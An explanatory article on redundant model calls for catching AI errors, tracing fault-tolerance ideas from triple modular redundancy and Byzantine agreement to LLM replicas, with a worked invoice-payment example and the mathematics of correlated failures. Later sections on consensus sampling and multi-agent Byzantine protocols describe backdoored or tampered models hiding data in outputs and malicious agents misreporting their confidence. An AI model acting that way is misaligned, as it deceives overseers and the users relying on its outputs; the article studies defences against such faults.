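# Redundant model calls for detecting AI errors, and why the copies fail together

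## Redundant model calls and the faults they look for

A redundant model call is a request to an AI model for work that another request already covers. The program that sends the requests compares the results and treats a difference as a sign that something has gone wrong. Engineers have long used the same technique in computer hardware and flight-control software, where two or three units do the same job and another component checks that their outputs match. The comparison can reveal a possible error even when nobody knows the right answer, but it misses the error if both calls return the same wrong answer.

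Suppose a company uses a program to pay its suppliers. The program sends a scan of each invoice to a language model, asks for the amount to pay, and schedules a transfer for the figure the model returns. One invoice lists office chairs at 1,150.00, tax at 230.00 and a total of 1,380.00. Lower down, in smaller type, the supplier credits a deposit of 400.00, which leaves 980.00 to pay. To guard against misreadings, the program sends every invoice to the model twice and pays only if the two figures match.

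A replica is any call, model or program whose output goes into such a comparison. Replicas are duplicate if they use the same model and settings, as the two invoice calls do, and diverse if they differ in model, prompt, language or method. The comparator is the rule for deciding whether two outputs count as the same answer. A comparator for invoice amounts is simple, though it has to treat "980.00" and "$980" as the same figure, while one for two paragraphs of free text is much harder to write.

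### What happens in a model call

A large language model produces text in small units called tokens: a word, part of a word, a few digits. From the invoice and the instruction it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next token. The drawing is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the leading candidates. The French developer Mistral gives the standard formula in its documentation. At temperature T, a token i with score yᵢ has the probability

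pᵢ = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(yₖ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a smudge on the chair invoice leaves two candidates for the middle digit of 980.00, an 8 with a score of 2 and a 3 with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives the 8 a probability of 73% and the 3 a probability of 27%. At 0.5 the probabilities are 88% and 12%, and at 2 they are 62% and 38%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the 8 approaches 100%, and a setting of 0 conventionally means that the software always picks the top-scoring token.

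Given the same numbers, two calls differ on that digit about 39% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 21% of the time at 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes the calls agree more often whether or not the 8 is right. If the supplier had printed 930.00, the lower temperature would produce more wrong payments and fewer alarms.

Even at temperature 0, replies can vary, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned in an earlier edition of its API reference, the manual for programmers who call the models. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to changes in batch size. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on traffic, and the underlying routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Because computers store numbers to limited precision, the order can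 change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The scores for the chair invoice therefore shift very slightly with other customers' traffic. Such a shift matters only where two tokens nearly tie, but once one token changes, every later token builds on it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects, for ordinary model calls, the popular explanation that graphics chips finish parallel work in an unpredictable order, because the same batch of requests, run again, gives exactly the same numbers.

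Two requests under the same model name may also run on slightly different implementations. *STALE* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, lists differences between endpoints (the addresses at which a provider offers a model) among the causes of varying replies, along with random sampling, batching and other effects on the server.

Developers cannot always choose how much the answers to duplicate calls vary. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings, and that some values return an error. The tutorial site Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. A team that sends duplicate calls to such a model gets whatever variation the provider's default produces.

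### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though the words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant until some input activates them.

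Suppose the model has learned in training to return the figure printed beside the word "total". That habit is the fault. It stays dormant on most invoices, where the total and the amount to pay are the same, and the chair invoice activates it. The error is the figure 1,380.00 in the payment queue. The failure comes when the bank transfers 400.00 too much. A comparison of two replicas does its work between the last two steps: it has to catch the wrong figure while it is still in the queue. (Machine-learning researchers use "error" for any wrong answer from a model. From the payment system's side the two usages agree, since a wrong answer in the queue has not yet done any harm.)

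### Three sources of a wrong figure, and what a second identical call can expose

The service that runs the model can fail even when the model itself is sound. A server may crash and return nothing. A defective chip may corrupt the computation but still produce a fluent reply with a wrong number in it. An operator may misconfigure the server so that it shrinks every scan before the model receives it, making the small print about the deposit illegible.

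Chance variation in sampling is another source of error. The service works as designed and the model usually reads the digit correctly, but this time it sampled the 3.

The remaining source is systematic error learned in training, such as a tendency to return the total. The wrong figure is then the model's most probable answer to this invoice, rather than the result of a malfunction or an unlucky draw.

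A second identical call helps more with some of these faults than others. A time limit on the reply will reveal a crash, so no comparison is needed. A second call is well suited to catching corrupted computation, because the two figures will probably differ if the defect is momentary or the second call runs on another machine. It reveals bad configuration only when one call happens to reach a machine with the wrong setting and the other reaches a machine without it. If the operator has applied the wrong setting everywhere, both calls lose the small print.

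*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) models sampling by assigning each input a probability q that a call answers it correctly. If the calls are independent once the input is fixed, the chance that exactly one of two calls is right is 2q(1−q). This chance peaks at 50% when q is one half and falls to zero when the model is either always right or always wrong. Two wrong answers may also differ from each other, which gives the comparator some further alarms. The paper notes that hidden reuse of server state between calls can break the independence condition, so a second call that picks up stored results from the first may be a less independent check than it appears.

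So repeated calls can't detect a purely systematic error. If the model returns 1,380.00 for the chair invoice every time, all the duplicates will agree on it, however many there are. Most real cases presumably lie on a scale between chance variation and systematic error. When q is 0.1, for example, two calls give one right and one wrong answer 18% of the time, and two wrong answers 81% of the time. The more systematic the error, the less likely a repeated call is to reveal it.

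Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinction for computers in general. Identical channels work against physical faults, assuming that hardware components fail independently. Running the job again also works against "elusive" faults, whose triggering conditions are hard to reproduce. But they hold that channels need separate designs to handle "solid" faults, which return whenever the same input does. A learned misreading that recurs on every call is a solid fault in this sense.

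A badly written prompt has the same effect as a fault the model learned. If the program had asked for "the total", 1,380.00 would be a reasonable answer to that prompt, but not the figure the program needed. Dependability engineers call this a specification fault, and it affects every replica that receives the prompt, including those that run on other models.

### Forms of redundancy

Repeating the same call is the easiest form of redundancy to set up, and it can detect only the faults just described. The other forms change something between calls in the hope that different mistakes will occur.

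One option is to alter the input. The program can reword the instruction, or send the scan in one call and text extracted from it in the other, so that a smudge or a shrunken image affects only one of them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, proposes varying the form of the input, the prompt or the model, and treating disagreement as a possible fault. The paper likens this to data diversity, a technique described by Ammann and Knight in 1988. A program receives the same logical input in different representations, since one may expose an error that another would hide.

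Asking another model goes further, since the second model may not share the tendency to return the total. The precedent is N-version programming, in which several teams write programs separately from one specification and the system votes on the outputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that classical N-version programming relied on keeping the teams apart, whereas with language models the builder chooses a model, a programming language and a prompting strategy for each version. These settings are easy to vary, but different settings do not guarantee different mistakes. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several replicas fail on the same input for a shared reason, and in principle this can happen to two models from rival companies as easily as to two copies of one model.

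A program can also use a model as a judge, showing it the invoice and the figure 1,380.00 and asking whether the figure is correct. The judge is not strictly a replica, because it assesses an answer instead of producing one, so there are no two figures for a comparator to match. This can be an advantage when answers are long and hard to compare. But the judge sees the first answer, which may influence its verdict in a way that it could not influence a fresh reading of the invoice.

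Every such check can itself fail in two ways. It may raise a false alarm, as when a crude comparator treats "980.00" and "$980" as different amounts, or it may fail to flag a wrong figure.

### Detection, masking and what follows an alarm

Two replicas are enough for detection, which means raising an alarm when the outputs differ. If one call returns 980.00 and the other 1,380.00, at least one is wrong, but comparing them doesn't show which.

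With three replicas, the system can mask errors as well as detect them, by outputting the answer that at least two replicas share and continuing without interruption. The output is correct as long as no more than one replica is wrong. Like detection, voting needs no answer key at the time of use, which makes it attractive in a running system.

Masking, however, can accept a wrong answer that detection would have flagged. Suppose three calls on the chair invoice return 1,380.00, 1,380.00 and 980.00, and 980.00 is correct. A system built for detection stops and raises an alarm, while a system built for masking pays 1,380.00. Avižienis and colleagues also warn that masking can conceal a gradual loss of redundancy. If one of three replicas has a bad setting and misreads every invoice, the other two will outvote it for months, and the operator will learn of the problem only when a second replica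 makes an error. Practical designs therefore usually log disagreements even while masking them.

One option after an alarm is to retry, which takes little compute and works well against a momentary fault in the service. If the disagreement keeps coming back, the fault is probably not momentary. Retrying *until two calls agree* is risky because it tends to settle on whatever answer the model gives most often. If the chance q that a call is right is 0.1, and the wrong answers are all alike, a matching pair will be wrong about 99 times in 100.

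The system can also abstain, leaving the invoice unpaid and reporting that it has no reliable figure. Engineers have long built hardware this way, with units that output nothing when they fail, rather than a wrong value. Alternatively, the system can ask a person. A clerk checking the chair invoice will probably find the deposit line, but clerks are expensive, so whether this is affordable depends on the rate of false alarms. The system also doesn't ask the clerk about invoices on which the replicas agreed.

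### Where the evidence comes from

How much a second call helps therefore depends on how often replicas are wrong together, and no single kind of study is enough to determine that. Research on distributed computing, where machines keep copies of the same data or computation, shows which guarantees replication can give and under what assumptions. Mathematical theory lets us calculate how much another vote adds for a given degree of shared failure, but not what that degree is.

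Researchers have compared programs written separately from one specification, first by human programmers and now by models, to test whether separate authors make different mistakes. Calling one model repeatedly can show how much of its error is random and how much recurs every time. Comparisons across many models test whether switching suppliers helps. Other experiments test whether a model checking an answer notices errors that a second attempt would miss.

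Training studies examine why models built by different companies share mistakes. Reports from deployed systems can show which faults occur outside the laboratory, including faults in the service itself, which benchmark experiments are not designed to find.

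## Replication in distributed computing and what carries over to model calls

Engineers were building reliable machines from unreliable parts long before language models existed. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) treats error as being as important to a machine's design as the intended logic. It uses a component called a "majority organ", which outputs whatever value most of its inputs carry. Each technique that followed gives a guarantee under an assumption about how parts fail, and model calls satisfy some of these assumptions much better than others.

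### Triple modular redundancy

*The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) applied majority voting to computers for space and military use. Three identical modules receive the same input, and a voting circuit passes on the output that at least two of them share. If each module works with probability R and the modules fail independently, the trio works with probability 3R² − 2R³. With 90% reliable modules, the trio is 97.2% reliable, but if R is below 50%, the trio is less reliable than a single module.

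It therefore matters where the votes take place. Lyons and Vanderkulk consider a computer that has to run for as long as its mean time to failure, which a single machine does about 37% of the time. Their formula gives only 31% if the whole computer is tripled, with one vote at the end. Splitting it into 60 modules and voting after each one gives 95%, as long as the voting circuits never fail. With voting circuits that are 99.9% reliable, the designer needs 67 modules to reach 95%, and beyond about 1,000 modules the failures of so many voting circuits outweigh the benefit.

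A model agent (a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps) presents the same choice. If most runs of a long task go wrong somewhere, voting on three finished results helps little. Voting after each step may help more, but the comparator can make a mistake at every vote. The agent has one advantage over Lyons and Vanderkulk's modules, which output a 0 or a 1, so that two wrong modules necessarily agree. An invoice amount can be wrong in many ways, so two replicas that err for unrelated reasons will rarely return the same figure.

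### State-machine replication

A payments ledger has to store state, while the modules in a voting circuit can work without it. State-machine replication, which Fred Schneider set out in a 1990 tutorial, keeps several copies of such a ledger identical. In the lecture slides *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Babay (2020) explains that the servers start in the same state and apply deterministic updates in the same order, so they all pass through the same sequence of states. The order matters because one update can change the effect of another. For example, adding 5% interest to a balance of 1,000.00 and then paying out 400.00 leaves 650.00, but paying out first leaves 630.00.

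Model calls violate the assumption that replicas are deterministic. Two working copies of an ordinary ledger program can't differ after the same updates, so a difference proves that something is broken. But if each copy uses a model to read the invoices, the two may record different amounts even when the service is working as designed.

The obvious fix is to have one replica call the model and send the answer to the others. The ledgers then match again, but the amount comes from a single model call, and the other replicas only store it. This protects the record if a server crashes, but it doesn't check whether the model read the invoice correctly.

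### The Byzantine generals

A crashed server is easier to handle than one that sends different information to different recipients. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the second kind of fault through a story. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Engineers now say a component has a Byzantine fault if it may return anything, including a plausible falsehood.

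Three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. He must obey a loyal commander, and the commander may be loyal, so he has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" has to retreat. So if the commander is the traitor and sends these two orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

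A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he now has. If one lieutenant lies, the other two orders outvote his false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, the lieutenants still end up with the same three orders and, by applying the same rule, reach the same decision. In general, agreement despite f traitors requires 3f+1 generals. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, had already overturned the common belief that three processors could tolerate one faulty one, and showed that digital signatures reduce the requirement to 2f+1.

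The invoice program needs only three replicas to mask one fault, because it sends every replica the same scan and collects the answers itself. If the program works correctly, the replicas cannot be given conflicting information. The larger number applies when replicas must agree by exchanging messages with each other.

The protocol gets the loyal generals to agree on a plan. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from causing a bad plan, but they found "bad plan" hard to define and did not try. They argued that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. That reasoning doesn't carry over to an invoice, where only one amount is right even if the replicas are almost evenly divided. The protocol also can't repair a bad input. Lamport and colleagues note that it can only ensure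 that all processors use the same value from a faulty input device. If a scanner has cut off the deposit line, the replicas will all use the same incomplete invoice.

### Four replicas with a shared bias

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, made Byzantine agreement fast enough for a working service. Their replicated file service ran only 3% slower than the standard unreplicated one. It too needs 3f+1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones. With n replicas, the system has to be able to proceed after hearing from n−f of them, since f may never answer. But the silent replicas may merely be slow, so f of those that did answer may be faulty. The correct answers outnumber the faulty ones only if n−2f is greater than f, so n must be at least 3f+1.

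In an example with f = 1, there are four replicas, numbered 0 to 3. Each calls a model to read invoices and keeps its own copy of the ledger. The client is the program that requests the invoice amount.

1. The client sends the chair invoice to replica 0, which is acting as the primary.
2. Replica 0 assigns the request a sequence number and passes it on to the other three.
3. Those three tell everyone which request they accepted under that number. A replica that holds the proposal and two matching messages knows that no other request can take the same number while replica 0 is primary.
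4. It then announces that it is ready to commit. Once it has three matching announcements, which may include its own, it asks its model for the amount and writes the answer in its ledger.
5. Each replica sends its answer to the client, which accepts a figure as soon as f+1 replicas, here two, have returned it.

Suppose a defective chip makes replica 3 return 930.00 while the others return 980.00. The client accepts 980.00. Two matching answers are enough because, if at most one replica is faulty, at least one of the two comes from a working replica.

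Suppose the chip is fine, but replicas 0, 1 and 2 use models that tend to return the figure beside "total". They return 1,380.00, and replica 3 returns 980.00. All the signatures and sequence numbers are valid. The client accepts 1,380.00 after receiving two matching answers, without raising an alarm. Replica 3's answer may arrive later, but the client has no reason under the protocol to check it. The replicas also certify their stored state periodically, for example every 100 requests, and a certificate needs only three matching copies. The wrong ledger therefore becomes the official one, and the replica with the right amount appears faulty.

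The theorem still holds, because it covers only cases with at most f faulty replicas and here there are three. The protocol does not measure f. The builder set it to 1, and the guarantee of a correct answer depended on that choice. Even two biased replicas could have caused the error if their answers had arrived first. Tolerating three faults would take ten replicas, but if the six extra ones share the bias, adding them only adds more wrong answers.

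Castro and Liskov explicitly assume that machines fail independently. To make this plausible under attack, they recommend that each machine run a different implementation of the service and a different operating system, with its own password and administrator. They suggest N-version programming as one way to get the different implementations. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog summary of their paper, cautions that many developers tend to make similar mistakes.

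A builder can improve this a little by having the client wait for all four answers and log any disagreement, which would reveal the three-to-one split on the chair invoice.

### Faults that vanish on retry and faults that return

The computer scientist Jim Gray popularised the name Heisenbug for elusive software faults and Bohrbug for solid ones. A Heisenbug usually depends on timing or a temporary condition in the machine, so it disappears on a retry, while a Bohrbug comes back. Published estimates of the share of software faults that a retry fixes range from a small minority to nearly all.

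An overloaded server causes Heisenbugs, and an unlucky draw in sampling behaves much like one. The model's tendency to return the total is a Bohrbug. A builder looking for faults in the service should therefore keep the model, prompt and settings the same and preferably send the second call to another machine. If sampling randomness is turned down as far as the provider allows, a mismatch probably comes from the service, because few other causes remain. A different model would be a poor choice for the second call, since two models may disagree about many invoices even when both services work correctly.

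To look for errors in the model, the builder should change the settings, because identical settings are likely to reproduce a Bohrbug. However, this makes a mismatch harder to interpret. Repeating each call unchanged helps to narrow down the cause. If a replica gives a different figure the second time, the likely cause is chance or the service.

Two older techniques also deal with Bohrbugs. Brian Randell's recovery blocks, from the 1970s, use a test instead of a vote. The system saves its state, runs a routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, it restores the saved state and tries a different routine, and it reports an error if every routine fails. A test for the chair invoice could add up the lines and subtract the deposit: 1,150.00 + 230.00 − 400.00 = 980.00. It would reject 1,380.00 even if every replica had returned it.

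This assumes that the test is good enough to catch the error. A test that only checks whether the figure appears on the invoice would accept 1,380.00. A test that checks the sum would also accept it if the same bad scan had hidden the deposit line. The test also has to run before the transfer, because restoring the saved state won't bring back money that has already reached the supplier's bank.

Data diversity, Ammann and Knight's technique of varying the form of the input, relies on the program failing only on a narrow range of inputs, so that an equivalent input will fall outside it. For example, a routine that miscalculates the sine of one angle may correctly handle two smaller angles that add up to it, and a standard formula then gives the sine of the original angle. The new input must have the same right answer as the old one, and it must avoid the fault. A sharper scan meets both conditions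 if the small print was illegible. Rewording the prompt may not meet either, because the model may wrongly return the total however the question is phrased, and careless rewording can change which answer is correct.

### Comparing bytes and comparing meanings

Castro and Liskov's replicas compare many messages by their digests, short codes that two different messages practically never share. Sound, deterministic replicas produce identical bytes, so even a one-byte difference matters. Model replies can agree while using different words. For example, "Pay 980.00" and "After the deposit, 980.00 remains" give the same amount. "Pay 1,380.00 less the deposit of 400.00" does too, but a comparator that picks out the first number reads it as 1,380.00.

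The builder can make replies easy to compare by asking for a bare number, which works for invoices but not for a legal opinion. Another option is to ask a further model whether two replies mean the same thing, but that model can also make mistakes, including ones it shares with the replicas. Lyons and Vanderkulk dealt with unreliable voters by tripling them too, on the assumption that they failed independently. Tripling the comparison model doesn't help when all three copies misunderstand the same sentence.

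Outputs can be hard to compare even when they are numbers. Suppose a comparator ignores differences of up to 1.00, and three calls return 979.20, 980.00 and 980.80. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third, so the builder has to decide whether this counts as unanimity. For ordered values, Lamport and colleagues offer the median as an alternative to the majority. The median here is 980.00, but it would also be 980.00 for 975.00, 980.00 and 1,380.00, so it hides disagreement unless the program checks for it separately. Accepting approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of replicas needed. Even if the generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another, more than two-thirds of them must still be loyal.

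### Byzantine agreement among model agents

Papers from 2025 and 2026 apply these protocols to groups of model agents that exchange messages. The story of the generals fits these groups rather well, because there may be no trusted central program. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) examines systems in which a leader proposes an answer for the other agents to approve. A run of faulty leaders causes long delays, since each rejected proposal means another round under a new leader. The group may also accept a poor answer from a leader that is weak rather than faulty, and the protocol has still worked as designed, since its purpose is to get the agents to agree.

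Other designs give some agents more weight than others. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that agents built on language models are more sceptical of erroneous messages than traditional agents. It proposes CP-WBFT, which weights each agent's contribution by its measured confidence, and claims superior performance with 85.7% of the agents (six in seven) faulty. This is compatible with the one-third limit because the limit applies to a guarantee against every possible behaviour, while the 85.7% comes from experiments with particular faults. Weighting by confidence can help only if wrong agents are less confident than right ones, and a model that has learned to return the total may give that answer with high confidence.

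*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that CP-WBFT relies on agents to report their own confidence honestly, which a malicious agent won't do. In its own design, the receiving agent works out how much confidence a message deserves. The paper also draws on an older family of algorithms in which each agent discards the most extreme values it receives before combining the rest. This is a sensible defence against a single malicious agent, but if most of the agents wrongly return 1,380.00, the algorithm would discard the correct value, 980.00, as extreme.

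### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare how likely each model was to produce a given output, instead of comparing the outputs themselves. Their method is meant for outputs whose danger nobody can see by inspection, such as an image with a hidden message or a long program with a planted vulnerability. They argue that the system shouldn't release an output that only one model was likely to produce.

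The builder chooses R, the maximum number of rounds, and s, the number of models out of k to treat as safe, without having to know which ones they are. In each round the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then computes the probability of that output under each of the k models. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

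Suppose two sound models each give 980.00 a probability of 0.9, 1,380.00 a probability of 0.099 and 9,800.00 a probability of 0.001. Someone has tampered with a third model so that it always returns 9,800.00. With s = 2, the algorithm accepts a draw of 980.00 with probability 0.45/0.6, or 75%, and a draw of 9,800.00 with probability 0.001/0.334, or about 0.3%. Over five rounds, it returns 9,800.00 about 0.2% of the time and abstains about 3% of the time. Picking one model at random would return 9,800.00 a third of the time.

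The chance of an unsafe output is guaranteed to be at most R times the average for the s safest models. In any one round, the chance of releasing a particular output equals the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign it. That can't exceed its average probability under any s models, including the s safest. There are at most R rounds, so the total chance is at most R times the safest models' average. The bound holds for any set of outputs one might want to avoid, even if nobody can recognise them.

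This result is strong for rare, malicious outputs but much weaker for ordinary mistakes. If the safest models misread 10% of invoices and R is 5, the bound on the error rate is 50%. If the two sound models in the example had given 1,380.00 a probability of 0.9, the algorithm would have accepted that figure as readily as it accepted 980.00. Kalai and colleagues say that if all the models produce unsafe outputs, the algorithm will too.

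How often it abstains depends on how much the models' output distributions overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities. With three models and an overlap of 0.2 between the two safe ones, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% for ten rounds and 4% for thirty. But thirty rounds also raise the bound on risk to thirty times the safe models' average risk. Kalai and colleagues prove their general limit on abstention only for cases where a majority of the models are safe.

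Kalai and colleagues ran what they call a sanity check of consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, using three sources based on the open model Janus-Pro-7B. One source hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time, while consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. Because there were only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of tampered images extends to 12%. The tampered source was also easy to detect because it assigned a probability of 1 to its own image.

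The algorithm requires access to output probabilities, so a builder can't use it through an interface that returns only text. It is also less suited to long answers than to yes-or-no decisions and other tightly constrained answers. The overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the output, because the same content can be worded in so many ways. This is another form of the comparator problem, since two models whose answers mean the same thing may assign almost no probability to each other's wording, and the algorithm then abstains.

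*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less often. It keeps the rejected candidates, and if every round fails, it tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the better-scoring candidates. This may suit someone waiting for a reply, but in the invoice program, where abstention serves as the alarm, the variant would sometimes send a payment instead of raising the alarm.

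Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, and the attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k−s models to get past the algorithm. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, and some work on many models from different developers.

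## The mathematics of replicas that fail together

Distributed computing protocols guarantee a correct answer only while the number of wrong replicas stays within a limit the builder must choose. The builder can use probability theory to calculate how often the replicas will exceed that limit, if someone has measured how much their errors overlap. The simplest calculation assumes that the errors overlap only by chance.

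### Independent votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, analysed groups that choose between two options by majority vote. If the members err independently and each is right more often than wrong, the group's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows. If each member is wrong more often than right, the group's accuracy falls as it grows.

If three replicas each misread an invoice with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two replicas are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1−p), or when all three are, which has probability p³. The sum is 3p² − 2p³, or 2.8% for p = 10%. This is Lyons and Vanderkulk's formula for three modules, written for failures instead of successes. Five replicas reduce the figure to 0.9% and nine to 0.09%, so large panels seem an easy way to make the system reliable.

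The calculations below count a vote as failed whenever most replicas are wrong, even if they give different wrong amounts. This way of counting somewhat overestimates how often wrong payments occur.

### Uneven difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs' failures are not independent even under ideal conditions. They considered the population of programs that programmers might write to one specification. The share of these programs that fail on an input x, written θ(x), measures how difficult x is. A builder picks two programs from this population at random and independently.

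On a particular input, both programs fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate of joint failure, we average this over all the inputs the system will meet, which gives E[θ²], where E stands for the average. The variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty varies, is by definition Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the joint failure rate under independence, since E[θ] is the failure rate of a single program. The variance can't be negative, so joint failures are at least as common as they would be under independence. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

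The same reasoning applies to replicas drawn from a population of models. Suppose that 90% of invoices are easy and 10% are hard, and that a randomly chosen model has a 5% chance of error on each easy invoice and a 55% chance on each hard one. A single model is wrong on 10% of invoices overall. Two models are both wrong on 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of them, over three times the 1% expected under independence.

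Two models can fail together without copying each other. Hard invoices make up 10% of all invoices but account for 55% of misreadings. When one model misreads an invoice, that invoice is therefore more likely to be hard, and the other model also misreads it 32.5% of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low failure rate doesn't imply independence. The departure from independence can be greatest when failures are rare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, work through an example in which 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and a few cause most programs to fail. A random program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a random pair fails together on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if failures were independent.

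Shared failures can also greatly increase the number of programs needed to reach a reliability target. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on about 0.02% of inputs, and only a tenth of the programs fail on even the hardest inputs. Five programs voting together fail about a hundred times less often than one, but if failures were independent, they would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they assumed a plausible distribution. The results are sensitive to that distribution, so the example doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

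Their result also concerns averages over many possible pairs of programs. Two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs, which is better than independence. A builder who has already chosen two models should therefore measure how often those two fail together.

### When more votes make things worse

Condorcet's theorem now applies to each input separately. A larger panel is more likely to be right on inputs where fewer than half of the population fail, and more likely to be wrong on inputs where more than half fail.

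In the invoice example, a vote among three models fails on 6.4% of invoices, not 2.8%. Five models do slightly better, at 6.0%, but seven fail on 6.1% and nine on 6.2%. As the panel grows, the vote becomes nearly perfect on easy invoices and nearly always wrong on hard ones, so the failure rate rises back toward 10%, the same as for a single model. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar optimum, at seven programs, in one of their examples.

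Voting can increase the failure rate even when the average error rate is low. If 1% of inputs each cause 60% of programs to fail and the rest cause no failures, a single program fails on 0.6% of inputs, a vote among three on 0.65%, and a very large panel on 1%. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting reduces the average failure rate if no input causes more than half of the programs to fail. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the invoice example shows.

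### Repeated calls to one model

Unlike a model call, a given program in Eckhardt and Lee's model either always fails on a given input or never does, so the only randomness is in which program is chosen. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) compares this with a model that Hughes published in 1987 for identical hardware components, such as two pumps of the same design in an emergency cooling system. Hughes let the probability of failure vary with operating conditions. Littlewood extended Hughes's model so that the same pump may start one day and fail the next under the same conditions.

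Duplicate calls behave more like the pumps. If a call answers an invoice correctly with probability q, the difficulty of that invoice for that model is 1 − q, and the variance formula holds as before. The probability that both calls fail lies between p² and p, where p is the model's average error rate. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, this probability is 1% if every invoice carries the same risk, but rises to 10% if the model always misreads a tenth of the invoices and never misreads the others. In that case, the second call reveals no errors.

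### Methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the analysis to versions that come from different methods. With two methods, A and B, each input has two difficulties, θA(x) and θB(x). The chance that a version from each fails is the average of their product:

P(both fail) = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

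The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose one model reads scanned invoices and another reads text extracted from them. A tenth of the invoices contain long tables, on which the scan reader fails 90% of the time and the text reader 10%. Another tenth contain handwritten corrections, on which these failure rates are reversed. Neither model fails on the rest, so each is wrong on 10% of all invoices. Two scan readers would fail together on 8.2% of invoices, while a scan reader and a text reader would do so on 1.8%.

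That is a large improvement, but 1.8% is still more than the 1% expected under independence, even though the two models have opposite weaknesses. Because 80% of invoices are easy for both, an error by either model still shows that the invoice belongs to the difficult fifth. The covariance is negative only if the opposite weaknesses outweigh the effect of invoices that are easy or hard for both models. If the scan reader had an 18% chance of failing on each invoice in one half of the set and a 2% chance in the other half, and the text reader had the reverse, joint failures would fall to 0.36%. Littlewood and colleagues regard negative covariance as possible but see no way to justify assuming it in a real application.

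A weaker result needs no such assumption. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, θAθB is never more than half of θA² + θB². A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. If A–A and B–B pairs fail together equally often, a mixed pair fails together no more often than either.

Mixing two methods can increase joint failures if one is much worse than the other. Suppose a good model fails 20% of the time on a tenth of invoices and never on the rest. Two replicas with this failure pattern fail together on 0.4% of invoices. Replacing one with a poor model that misreads 30% of every kind of invoice raises joint failures to 0.6%, even though the poor model's errors are unrelated to the good one's.

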